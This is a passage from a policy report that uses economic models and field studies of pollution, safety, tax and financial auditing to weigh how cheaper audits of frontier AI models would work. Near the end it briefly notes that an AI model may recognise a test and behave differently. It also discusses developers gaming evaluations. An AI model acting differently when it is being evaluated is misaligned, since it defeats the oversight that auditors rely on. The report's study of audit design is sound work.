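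Someone has to enforce such rules. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration within a year. Only 41% met the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all 12 scored zero.

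Registration can also lead a dishonest developer to fake results. In one of Felgenhauer's examples, a researcher who may test freely runs up to four experiments and never fakes a result. The editor who decides on publication gains 1 from each true claim published and loses 1 from each false one, for an average of 0.204. One honest registered experiment would raise that average to 0.30. But the researcher can no longer try again after a failure. The claim then still has a 20% chance of being true, which makes faking just worthwhile, so the researcher fakes a result and the editor's average falls to zero. An AI developer could fake a result by training the model on the test questions or by having a different model answer them, so a registry works best when the auditor can confirm which model it is testing.

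A more surprising objection is that secrecy can encourage useful testing. In Herresthal (2020), *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, a company and a regulator both want to keep unsafe products off the market, but the regulator is more cautious. Suppose both are 85% confident that a model is safe, and the regulator needs 80% confidence to approve it while the company needs only 50% to release it. If a test is right 70% of the time, one failure would lower their confidence to 71%. The regulator would then block a model the company still wanted to release, so a company that must report every test may prefer not to test at all. If it could test in private, it could test freely and withdraw the model if three failures in a row lowered its confidence to 31%. Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* also found that a party reporting research results does more research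 when nobody can observe how much it does, and that compulsory disclosure can therefore leave society worse off.

For AI, the weakest assumption in the retesting model is that each test gives independent evidence. If an auditing agent never asks about the subject that triggers a fault, the AI model will pass every time, and ten registered passes will prove little more than one. The retesting model also leaves out repair. In practice, a developer whose AI model fails a test may fix the fault and test again, which cheap internal testing is supposed to encourage. A registry that counted every failure during development against the final product would discourage developers from testing and fixing faults in this way. It makes more sense to register the tests of the version that the developer plans to release, and to withhold some of those tests from the developer until then.

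### Inspectors and developers that cut corners

So far the developer has ordered the audit. In the inspection game, an inspector decides whether to carry one out. Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues applied this game to problems such as arms control, and George Tsebelis applied it to crime and policing. A developer either follows its safety rules or cuts corners, which saves it *g*. An inspector either inspects, at a cost of *c*, or does nothing. If the developer has cut corners, an inspection detects this with probability *d*. If it does, the developer pays a penalty *F* and the inspector gains *b*, which might be a fine, a better reputation or the value it places on preventing harm. Neither sees the other's choice in advance.

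No fixed choice is stable. If developers always obeyed, inspecting would be a waste of money, but if inspectors stopped, developers would cut corners. In equilibrium both sides vary what they do, just often enough that neither could gain by changing. If a share *v* of developers cut corners, an inspection is worth *vdb* to the inspector on average, and if the inspector checks a share *p* of developers, cutting corners costs a developer *pdF*. Setting each equal to what it is weighed against gives

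*vdb* = *c*, so *v* = *c*/(*db*), and

*pdF* = *g*, so *p* = *g*/(*dF*).

The rate of violations therefore depends on the inspector's costs and gains, and the rate of inspections depends on the developer's. As Tsebelis emphasised, this has the odd result that a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged.

The table sets *b* at 100, *F* at 10 and *g* at 2, and shows what happens to 100 developers when inspections get cheaper.

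| Cost of an inspection | Detection rate | Developers that cut corners | Inspections | Violators caught | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

When the cost of an inspection falls from 20 to 2 and accuracy stays the same, violations drop from 25% to 2.5%. The inspector inspects no more often than before, so someone counting audits would see no effect. If the detection rate also halves, violations are still far below the original level.

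Inspection no longer deters violations once the detection rate falls below 0.2. At a rate of 0.1, a developer that is certain to be inspected expects a penalty of only 0.1 × 10 = 1, less than the 2 it saves by cutting corners. Every developer then cuts corners, and the inspector inspects them all, at a cost of 2 per inspection, but catches only one violator in ten. This is the worst outcome in the table for safety, yet it has the most inspections and the most violators caught, so an agency that measured its success by either number would think it was doing well. A larger penalty does help at this detection rate. Raising *F* from 10 to 40 would reduce violations to 20%.

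An audit's chance of catching a deficiency depends on its coverage as well as its accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in each one checked. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. The book argues that automated checks raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost. But a tool that covered all 20 controls with a detection rate of 10% would have only a 10% chance of catching the deficiency, and repeating the audit would not raise that chance if the tool missed the deficiency for the same reason every year.

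An inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In the example, a public and binding promise to inspect 26% of developers at a detection rate of 0.8 makes the expected penalty 2.08, slightly more than the gain from cutting corners, so nobody does it. The promise has to be binding because the inspector then catches no one and would like to stop inspecting. For 100 developers, the policy costs 520 at the old price and 52 at the new one. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies commitments of this kind and proves that cheaper audits or higher penalties can only help the auditing body and society. In its model, though, an audit always detects a false report.

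For frontier AI, the inspection game's main weakness is its assumption that the inspector chooses whom to check and gains from finding faults. Many third-party auditors need the developer's permission and some depend on its money, so finding a fault may lose them future work, especially if they compete for clients. If *b* is zero or negative, an auditor has no reason to look hard, however cheap audits become. The game also treats faults as deliberate, like skipping a test, which a penalty can deter. Penalties can't deter faults that a company doesn't know about, although they may encourage it to look for them. Finally, *d* may not stay fixed, because developers that face the same automated audit each time can learn what it looks for.

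### Effort on the faults that get measured

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so it can be better to keep all rewards weak. Suppose that a developer has ten safety engineers, five working on faults that an audit can detect and five on faults it can't, and that each group repairs eight faults a year. When customers start asking for the audit, the developer moves four engineers from the second group to the first. The nine engineers now in the first group repair ten faults a year, because they fix the easy ones first, and the one left in the second group repairs two. Audit results improve, but total repairs fall from 16 to 12.

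Cheap auditing makes this more likely if it spreads automated tests faster than other checks. It could also reduce the danger by making more kinds of fault measurable. The danger is greatest where the two kinds of work need the same people's time, and smallest where one repair fixes both kinds of fault.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a related problem that arises even when visible and invisible work don't compete. An AI vendor chooses how much to reduce the risk of harm and how easy to make its system to audit. Customers demand a minimum level of auditability. Going above that level wins no extra customers and gives regulators more evidence for penalties, so the vendor stops at the minimum. It would stop there even if auditability cost nothing to provide, because the expected penalties would still rise. Lower audit costs alone would therefore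 not persuade this vendor to exceed the minimum.

In Burnat and Davidson's illustrative example, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. When customers would find it hard to switch vendors and nobody else audits the system, the vendor reduces this chance to 37%, while the best level for society is zero. Making it easier to switch reduces it to 27%, because customers who can leave have more reason to monitor the system. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero, though Burnat and Davidson warn that third-party audits can themselves become a show of compliance. Unlike Holmström and Milgrom, they find that a higher minimum standard leads the vendor to reduce harm somewhat more, because the standard produces more evidence. Which prediction holds for a developer depends on whether its safety staff have time to spare.

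### Faults that a developer would rather not know about

A developer may also prefer not to test its model if courts treat companies more harshly for faults they knew about. In the earlier cost example, the audit fee fell from 100 to 46 and a serious fault cost 1,000 to repair. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of such a fault, an audit would certainly find it, and the developer would then have to repair it. The audit costs the developer the fee plus an expected 100 in repairs. Without the audit, the developer expects to pay 10% of the damages it would owe for a fault it didn't know about.

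| Damages for an unknown fault | Most the developer would pay for an audit | Buys at 100? | Buys at 46? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Nothing | No | No |
| 1,600 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 200 | Yes | Yes |

The lower fee changes behaviour only in the middle row. When damages for unknown faults are low, the developer would refuse even a free audit. This supports what Burnat and Davidson call outcome-linked liability, where a company pays for harm whether or not anyone can show what it knew. Damages for unknown faults then rise, which gives the developer a reason to search for those faults.

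Requiring developers to publish their test results can make them more reluctant to test. Herresthal describes an older result by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite about a seller who can test a product once for free. If the law requires the seller to disclose any result, the seller doesn't test, and buyers believe the seller's claim to have no results. The seller does test when disclosure is voluntary, because buyers would otherwise suspect a bad result. A disclosure rule may therefore also need to require testing, which is easier to demand when audits are cheaper.

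In the model in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), companies risk lawsuits if they conceal bad news. This makes silence more reassuring to investors, so companies have less need to announce good news. Stricter legal penalties can therefore be an efficient way to get information to investors. But the penalties apply to bad news that a company already has, so a developer that never ran the test would not face them.

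Insurers could in principle push developers to look for faults in their models, since insurers pay when things go wrong. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that promise compensation if their staff fail to catch an AI system's error. In the model, extra insurance money doesn't make this promise a better signal of a firm's competence unless the insurer also audits the firm. Cheaper audits could let an insurer check more of its clients, but the audits would still have to distinguish competent firms from incompetent ones.

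### Paying AI auditors to look hard

A few recent models deal with AI audits directly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, as a game between an operator that decides how thoroughly to delete and an auditor that decides how intensively to inspect. It assumes the auditor knows the technical characteristics that determine what deletion costs the operator, but outside auditors of frontier models often know much less.

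Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. Auditors either pay 1 unit for good tools, which give them a 60% detection rate, or save the money and detect nothing. AI companies see whether their auditor is good, then decide whether to work safely. In the cases of most interest, companies work safely under a good auditor and take risks under a bad one.

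In Bova and colleagues' model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. A company that faces a good auditor behaves well, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and ends up with a payoff 1 lower than a bad auditor's. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to taking risks. Rewarding catches works in the inspection game because developers don't know whether an inspection is coming. In this model, companies can see the quality of the audit in advance, as a developer that chooses its own auditor probably can.

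They recommend paying every auditor a fixed sum and taking it back from any auditor that turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor facing a well-behaved company gains 0.2, while a bad auditor loses the payment and is left with nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being good. If better tools cut that cost from 1 to 0.3, a payment just above 0.3 would be enough. Under the bounty, the same tools would only reduce a good auditor's loss to 0.3, so auditors would still choose to be bad.

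The recommended scheme slows companies down for little benefit where the true risk is low. Its effects are also weaker with 10 AI companies in the market than with 50, and frontier AI has few developers. The government also has to find the faults that auditors missed by monitoring AI systems after release and investigating incidents, and cheaper audits before release don't cover the cost of that work.

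## Field experiments and natural experiments with inspectors

The best evidence on how checking changes behaviour comes from studies outside AI, on pollution, workplace safety and tax. Honest audits and continuous measurement reduced pollution where officials were ready to act on the results. More frequent checks had mixed effects. Random inspections prevented injuries in California, but doubling inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat mostly led to more citations for violations.

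### Auditors who no longer depended on the plants

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and officials all considered the system unreliable, even though an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

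The usual fee did not cover a proper audit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average ($480 at the time), but a full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly moved about half of the 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to the new system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.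 The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers made the same back-checks at some plants still under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for smoke particles, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

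The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and also reported more violations at the plants they audited under the new one, so better firms joining the new system can't be the only explanation for the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11, because a few extreme readings in the comparison group had inflated it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

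The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern, because they made an honest audit a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed or whether a higher fee alone would have helped. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new system paid 21,000 more. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent results. There are some hints about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and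 auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their clients.

If a new sensor had cut the cost of a full audit from 40,000 rupees to 10,000, the usual fee would have covered honest measurement. But plants would still have chosen their auditors, and an auditor that reported violations would still have risked losing the client. AI auditing tools could have the same limited effect on a third-party auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract.

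The researchers estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 more per plant and yields about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. The regulator later adopted random assignment and preset fees, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by the research funder 3ie.

### Twice as many inspections

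The same researchers and regulator ran a second trial at about the same time, using the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports on 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit trial. The regulator was supposed to inspect the smaller plants at least once a year and the larger ones every 90 days, but it carried out only about half of the required inspections. The trial paid for extra inspection teams, which included recently retired scientists. Every morning, each team received a random list of plants from the half of the sample chosen for extra inspections.

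Inspections rose from 1.40 to 3.24 a year, and plants noticed the increase. Citations for breaking pollution limits more than doubled, but the regulator imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties, such as cutting off power, and plants did not install noticeably more equipment to control pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose from 61% by 3.6 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant increase, and average pollution did not clearly fall.

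The extra inspections mostly found moderate violators. In the first year, the regulator found 35 plants polluting at more than five times the legal limit in the group with extra inspections, and 33 in the other group. The regulator already knew where to find most of the extreme polluters. Without the extra teams, it inspected 44% of plants less than once a year but visited some as often as nine times.

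A made-up example shows why targeting matters so much. Suppose that 10 out of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and that an experienced official can name 20 suspects that include 8 of them. Inspecting all 100 plants instead of just the 20 suspects takes five times as many inspections but finds only 2 more extreme polluters.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the researchers' funder based on preliminary results, suggests that the effect was weak because sanctions were too many steps removed from an inspection to worry plants much. The researchers' final paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), puts more weight on poor targeting. In simulations using a model fitted to the trial's data, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial had no group that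 received extra inspections chosen by officials, so it could not test this explanation directly.

The two accounts are compatible. Random inspections reached many plants with moderate violations, which the regulator seldom punished severely. In the inspection game, a violator who is caught is penalized, but here a citation often had no further consequences. Cheaper inspections would have led to more such citations, unless the regulator also changed which plants it inspected or how it responded to violations.

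### Random inspections that prevented injuries

Random workplace inspections reduced injuries in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace-safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. According to Levine's 2012 testimony of the same title to a US House subcommittee, inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The decline in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs, lost sales or were more likely to close.

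The researchers counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, because inspections can change how many injuries employers record in their own logs. Employers must keep these logs, and inspectors often find them incomplete and order employers to improve them. An inspection can therefore make a workplace look more dangerous when only its record-keeping has improved. Levine points to the late 1980s, when the federal government fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records and the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. Anyone who judges AI audits by the number of reported incidents faces the same problem.

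Levine estimates that one random inspection saved an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, counting indirect costs such as lost production. The estimate is rough because it rests partly on an insurer's survey of executives. But if it is approximately right, these employers had left hazards in place that cost them money, and a visit from an inspector led them to act. This supports the hopeful prediction that AI developers would fix many faults if cheap audits brought the faults to their attention.

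*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning, the researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

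Random inspections worked better in the United States than in Gujarat, possibly because safer workplaces save employers money, while cleaner waste water mainly benefits the neighbours. The number of earlier inspections may also matter. The Californian study measured the effect of a single random inspection, while the plants in Gujarat already received 1.4 inspections a year on average, and managers may learn more from the first visit than from the third. Neither study tested these explanations, and the studies differ in many other ways.

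### Monitoring that never stops

Cheap automation can replace occasional checks with continuous ones. China automated its air-pollution monitors after years when local officials had an incentive to report clean air. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

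The air itself had probably not changed when reported pollution jumped. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and, in the full sample, found no matching jump in an independent measure of pollution. The old figures had apparently been too low. After more accurate figures appeared, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Automation improved the information and helped people protect themselves, but this comparison does not show that it made the air cleaner.

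*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) found that monitors also reduced pollution in 177 Chinese cities that received their first monitors, 552 in all, in 2015. The study used more than 55,000 records of action against polluters, and measured pollution by satellite so that local officials could not alter the figures. Central government rules set how many monitors each city was supposed to get based on its population and area, so the study could separate the effect of the monitors from other differences between cities. Each additional monitor increased enforcement by about 20% and reduced pollution by about 3%.

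Local officials also used their powers more selectively. They imposed stricter punishments on heavy polluters, and they became more active when low rainfall made pollution worse. The monitors helped them decide where and when to act, which random inspections in Gujarat did not do. Enforcement stayed the same for water and solid waste, which the monitors did not measure.

The monitors seem to have worked only where someone had a reason to use the data. China's central government promotes mayors partly for meeting pollution targets, and Axbard and Deng found evidence that monitoring was effective only in cities whose mayors were young enough to still hope for promotion. Monitors also had a larger effect after the central government moved control of them from local governments to outside companies, although Axbard and Deng are cautious about this comparison. Some local governments had tried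 to tamper with the data, so even automatic monitors needed an independent operator.

Occasional monitoring can be misleading when polluters know in advance which days count. Many US monitors measured particles only once every six days, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary improvement. As a result, the official readings made the air look slightly cleaner than it was.

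An AI developer can prepare for an audit that takes place once, shortly before release. If tests cost a tenth as much, an auditor could spread them over the year and run them without notice, or keep testing after release. This is one of the strongest arguments that lower costs can improve safety, but the auditor would need standing access to the model that customers actually use.

### Competing on leniency

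Drivers in New York State can choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited the price of a test, so garages could not attract many customers by charging less, and some seem to have offered more lenient tests instead.

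This study is weaker evidence than the trials in Gujarat, because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But its results fit with customers switching garages after a failed test. The test used a machine reading and a numerical standard, so precise measurement alone did not prevent leniency.

Cheap auditing tools could create similar competition in AI. A firm with a good auditing agent might need fewer experts, so more firms could enter the market, giving developers lower fees and shorter waits. But if developers chose their own auditors, a new firm without a reputation might find leniency the easiest way to win clients. Developers that wanted the truth would still pay for a strict audit, as would those whose customers could tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

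### Cheap audits and the choice of target

The cost of an audit can determine who gets audited, as it does at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agency's cheapest audits are letters asking people to prove part of their tax return. It sends many of these to low-income families who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. A typical letter asks for proof that a child lives with the claimant. If the family does not reply, the IRS can refuse the credit, so a refusal may show only that someone moved or did not understand the letter.

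Audits of wealthy people take more time and more experienced staff. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported in *Tax Compliance* (2022) that the IRS audited 0.9% of individual tax returns for 2010 and 0.25% for 2019. Audit rates fell more for people with high incomes. IRS officials said audits of low-income taxpayers were more automated, so the agency could continue them with fewer staff.

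These cheap audits brought in more than they cost, but an agency with a fixed budget could have collected more by moving some of the money to difficult cases. Boning, Hendren and colleagues estimated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023) that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brought in more than $12, compared with about $5 for people with below-average incomes. Both figures include the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit.

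An AI auditor could make a similar mistake. Automated tests are cheapest for faults that appear in short conversations, and they quickly produce long lists of findings. Faults that appear only after days of work inside a company's own software cost far more to look for. An auditor who measures success by findings per dollar may neglect these faults even if they are much more dangerous.

### Why the results differ

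The table compares the studies by what happened on paper and what happened in the world.

| Setting | Change or difference in checking | Reports and enforcement | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, audits | Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and a bonus | False passes fell by about 80% | Pollution fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
| Gujarat, inspections | More than twice as many, with the extra ones at random | Citations more than doubled | Compliance rose slightly; average pollution did not clearly fall |
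| California, workplaces | A random inspection | Injury logs were too unreliable to use | Injuries fell by 9.4% |
| China, automation | Automatic readings | Reported pollution rose by 35% | No clear change in the air; more searches for masks |
| China, new monitors | One more monitor in a city | Enforcement rose by about 20% | Pollution fell by about 3% |
| United States, air | Measurement every sixth day | Readings made the air look cleaner | Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days |
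| New York, vehicles | More competing garages | More vehicles passed | Not measured |
| United States, tax | Cheap audits by letter | Low-income audits continued while others fell more | Less revenue per dollar than audits of high earners |

The two trials in Gujarat are the most useful to compare because they shared a regulator, a set of penalties and many of the same plants. The audit reform gave the regulator honest reports on plants it was willing to punish, while the extra inspections mainly gave it more reports on plants it usually left alone. Among plants with extra inspections, the audit reform had no detectable effect on pollution, which the researchers found puzzling. One explanation they offer is that the audits revealed little beyond what inspectors had already found.

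Independence and consequences both mattered, and neither seems to have been enough alone. Gujarat's regulator could impose harsh penalties throughout, but this did little good while auditors were hiding violations. In China, the monitors provided reliable data, but they appear to have reduced pollution only where mayors expected to gain from acting on the data. California is a partial exception, because employers there had their own reasons to prevent injuries. Developers may likewise have their own reasons to fix some AI faults. A developer whose model deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has a reason to repair that fault once it learns of it. It has less reason to repair a fault that mainly endangers people who aren't its customers.

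None of these studies isolated the effect of cheaper checks. They are mainly useful for deciding how to spend the savings from cheaper AI audits. In the earlier worked example, new tools reduced the cost of an audit from 100 to 46. A regulator could therefore pay for both an audit and a second auditor to repeat it from scratch for a total of 92. Repeating only a fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat, would bring the average cost to about 55. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, spending money on checking the auditors is likely to do more good than spending it on more audits by firms that the developers choose.

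### From smoke to AI models

Back-checks are harder in AI. Gujarat's limit for smoke particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure the same chimney in the same way a few days later. A large difference between the readings was good evidence that someone had cheated or been careless. Two honest auditors of an AI model can reach different conclusions because they asked different questions or disagreed about what counts as deception. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checker could then encourage auditors to run only the standard tests, on which everyone gets the same answer.

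Regulators could test AI auditors with planted faults instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could likewise include a model with a known fault among those an auditor examines. AuditBench already contains such models. This method would catch auditors that did no work, but it would be a weaker test of their ability to find faults that nobody had planted.

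Researchers would also find it harder to measure the results of a trial with AI auditors. They could use satellites and insurance claims to measure pollution and injuries without relying on the inspectors. AI has no comparable record of how often models deceive people, and the most serious harms that AI audits are meant to prevent may be too rare to measure. Even if a trial produced more honest reports, it might take years to find out whether anyone was safer.

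The trial in Gujarat had 473 plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms, and its auditors needed only about a day for each visit. AI has only a few frontier developers, and an auditor may need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year, so that it has time to learn about the client. That could work for AI, though a longer relationship also gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the developer. With so few developers, a regulator has little need to choose which companies to inspect. It must instead choose which of the many possible situations to test a model in, without a long record of violations to guide it.

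A factory manager might run the filters only on inspection day, a problem that unannounced visits solve. Unlike a chimney, an AI model may itself recognise a test and change its behaviour, even if its developer has no wish to mislead anyone. Preventing this requires tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, which are likely to remain among the more expensive ones.

The warnings from these studies probably apply to AI more reliably than the successes do. Gujarat's reform depended on precise measurements, interchangeable auditors and a regulator that had cut off the water or power of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Frontier AI has much less precise measurements and far fewer qualified auditors. But the conflict of interest arises whenever a client chooses its auditor and prefers good news. In Gujarat it led auditors to misreport readings that another engineer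 could have checked within days, and a false conclusion about an AI model would usually be much harder to expose.

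## Studies of financial auditors and rating agencies

Companies listed on a stock exchange also choose and pay their own auditors, yet evidence suggests that audits make their accounts more reliable. When these audits became cheaper to perform, auditors passed on part of the saving as lower fees, mainly to clients who knew that the work had shrunk or who could threaten to leave. Competition may be a bigger danger than low cost. Credit ratings, which companies also pay for, became less accurate when a third large agency gained market share.

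### How the market for company audits works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the company pays an outside accounting firm to check them for errors large enough to mislead an investor. Investors and lenders can read the auditor's opinion for free, but they learn little from it about how thorough the audit was, because the wording is largely standard and can be the same for a careful audit and a careless one.

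Auditors still have reasons to be careful. A scandal can drive away their other clients. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with destroying documents about Enron, a client that had hidden its debts. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue the auditor. Official inspectors also re-examine a sample of audits each year. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council inspected 116 audits for its 2026 review, and 79% needed no more than limited improvements, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026).

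The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026) reports that many British audit firms dropped their riskier clients after several corporate failures brought tougher scrutiny. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate large audits, so a company that loses its auditor may have few others to turn to.

### Low opening fees and independence

Auditors sometimes win a client by charging less for the first audit than it costs them, a practice known as low balling. Critics feared that the auditor would then be lenient with the client to recover the loss. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, argued that the threat to independence comes from the profits an auditor expects later, and that the low first fee is a result of those expected profits.

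Suppose an audit costs an audit firm 140 in the first year, when it has to learn the client's business, and 100 in each of the next four years. After the first year, a rival would have to spend 440 on the four remaining audits, while the current auditor would spend only 400. The current auditor can therefore charge 110 a year without losing the client and make a total profit of 40 over those four years. Firms competing for the client will give up this profit in advance by lowering the first-year fee to 100, 40 below cost.

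By the second year, the auditor has already taken that loss, so its decisions depend on the 40 it will earn unless the client dismisses it for reporting a problem. If a regulator banned low opening fees, the auditor would charge 140 in the first year but still have 40 to lose afterwards, so it would be just as tempted to be lenient.

An auditor's other clients reduce this temptation. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, calls the diversification of fee income the key ingredient of private incentives for quality. Suppose the auditor has 50 other clients, each worth 40 in future profit, and a lenient, careless audit has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that drives them all away. The expected loss is 100, which exceeds the 60 the auditor gains by keeping a client worth 40 and saving 20 by doing less work.

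| Auditor's position | Gain from a lenient, careless audit | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 other clients, each worth 40 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 100 | Careful |
| 10 other clients, each worth 40 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 20 | Lenient |
| 50 other clients, each worth 10 because of competition | 10 + 20 = 30 | 25 | Lenient |
| The same, with tools that make careful work cheaper | 10 + 5 = 15 | 25 | Careful |

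Better tools can therefore make auditors either more or less careful. They reduce the amount an auditor saves by skipping work, which makes careful audits more likely. But if the tools also allow many new firms to compete, each client becomes less profitable and a good reputation is worth less.

### What happened when a third rating agency grew

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. They used to charge the investors who read their ratings, but in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread, they began to charge the companies instead. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded in the 1990s. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

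*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's uneven growth across industries to study how competition affected the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch had a larger market share, both agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings explained bond prices less well. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer "investment grade" rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

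Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so the companies there had not become harder to judge. Companies also could not easily avoid a strict agency, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds in the US whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, as in the third row of the table above.

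Competition can improve quality. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. Other research found benefits from competition among equity analysts, who forecast company profits. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can soon compare their forecasts with the results. Rating agencies, by contrast, are paid by the companies they rate, and a bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating. AI audits are more like credit ratings than analysts' forecasts when the developer chooses the auditor and the audit concerns a rare disaster, since years may pass before anyone learns whether a reassuring report was wrong.

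### Cheaper audits of internal controls

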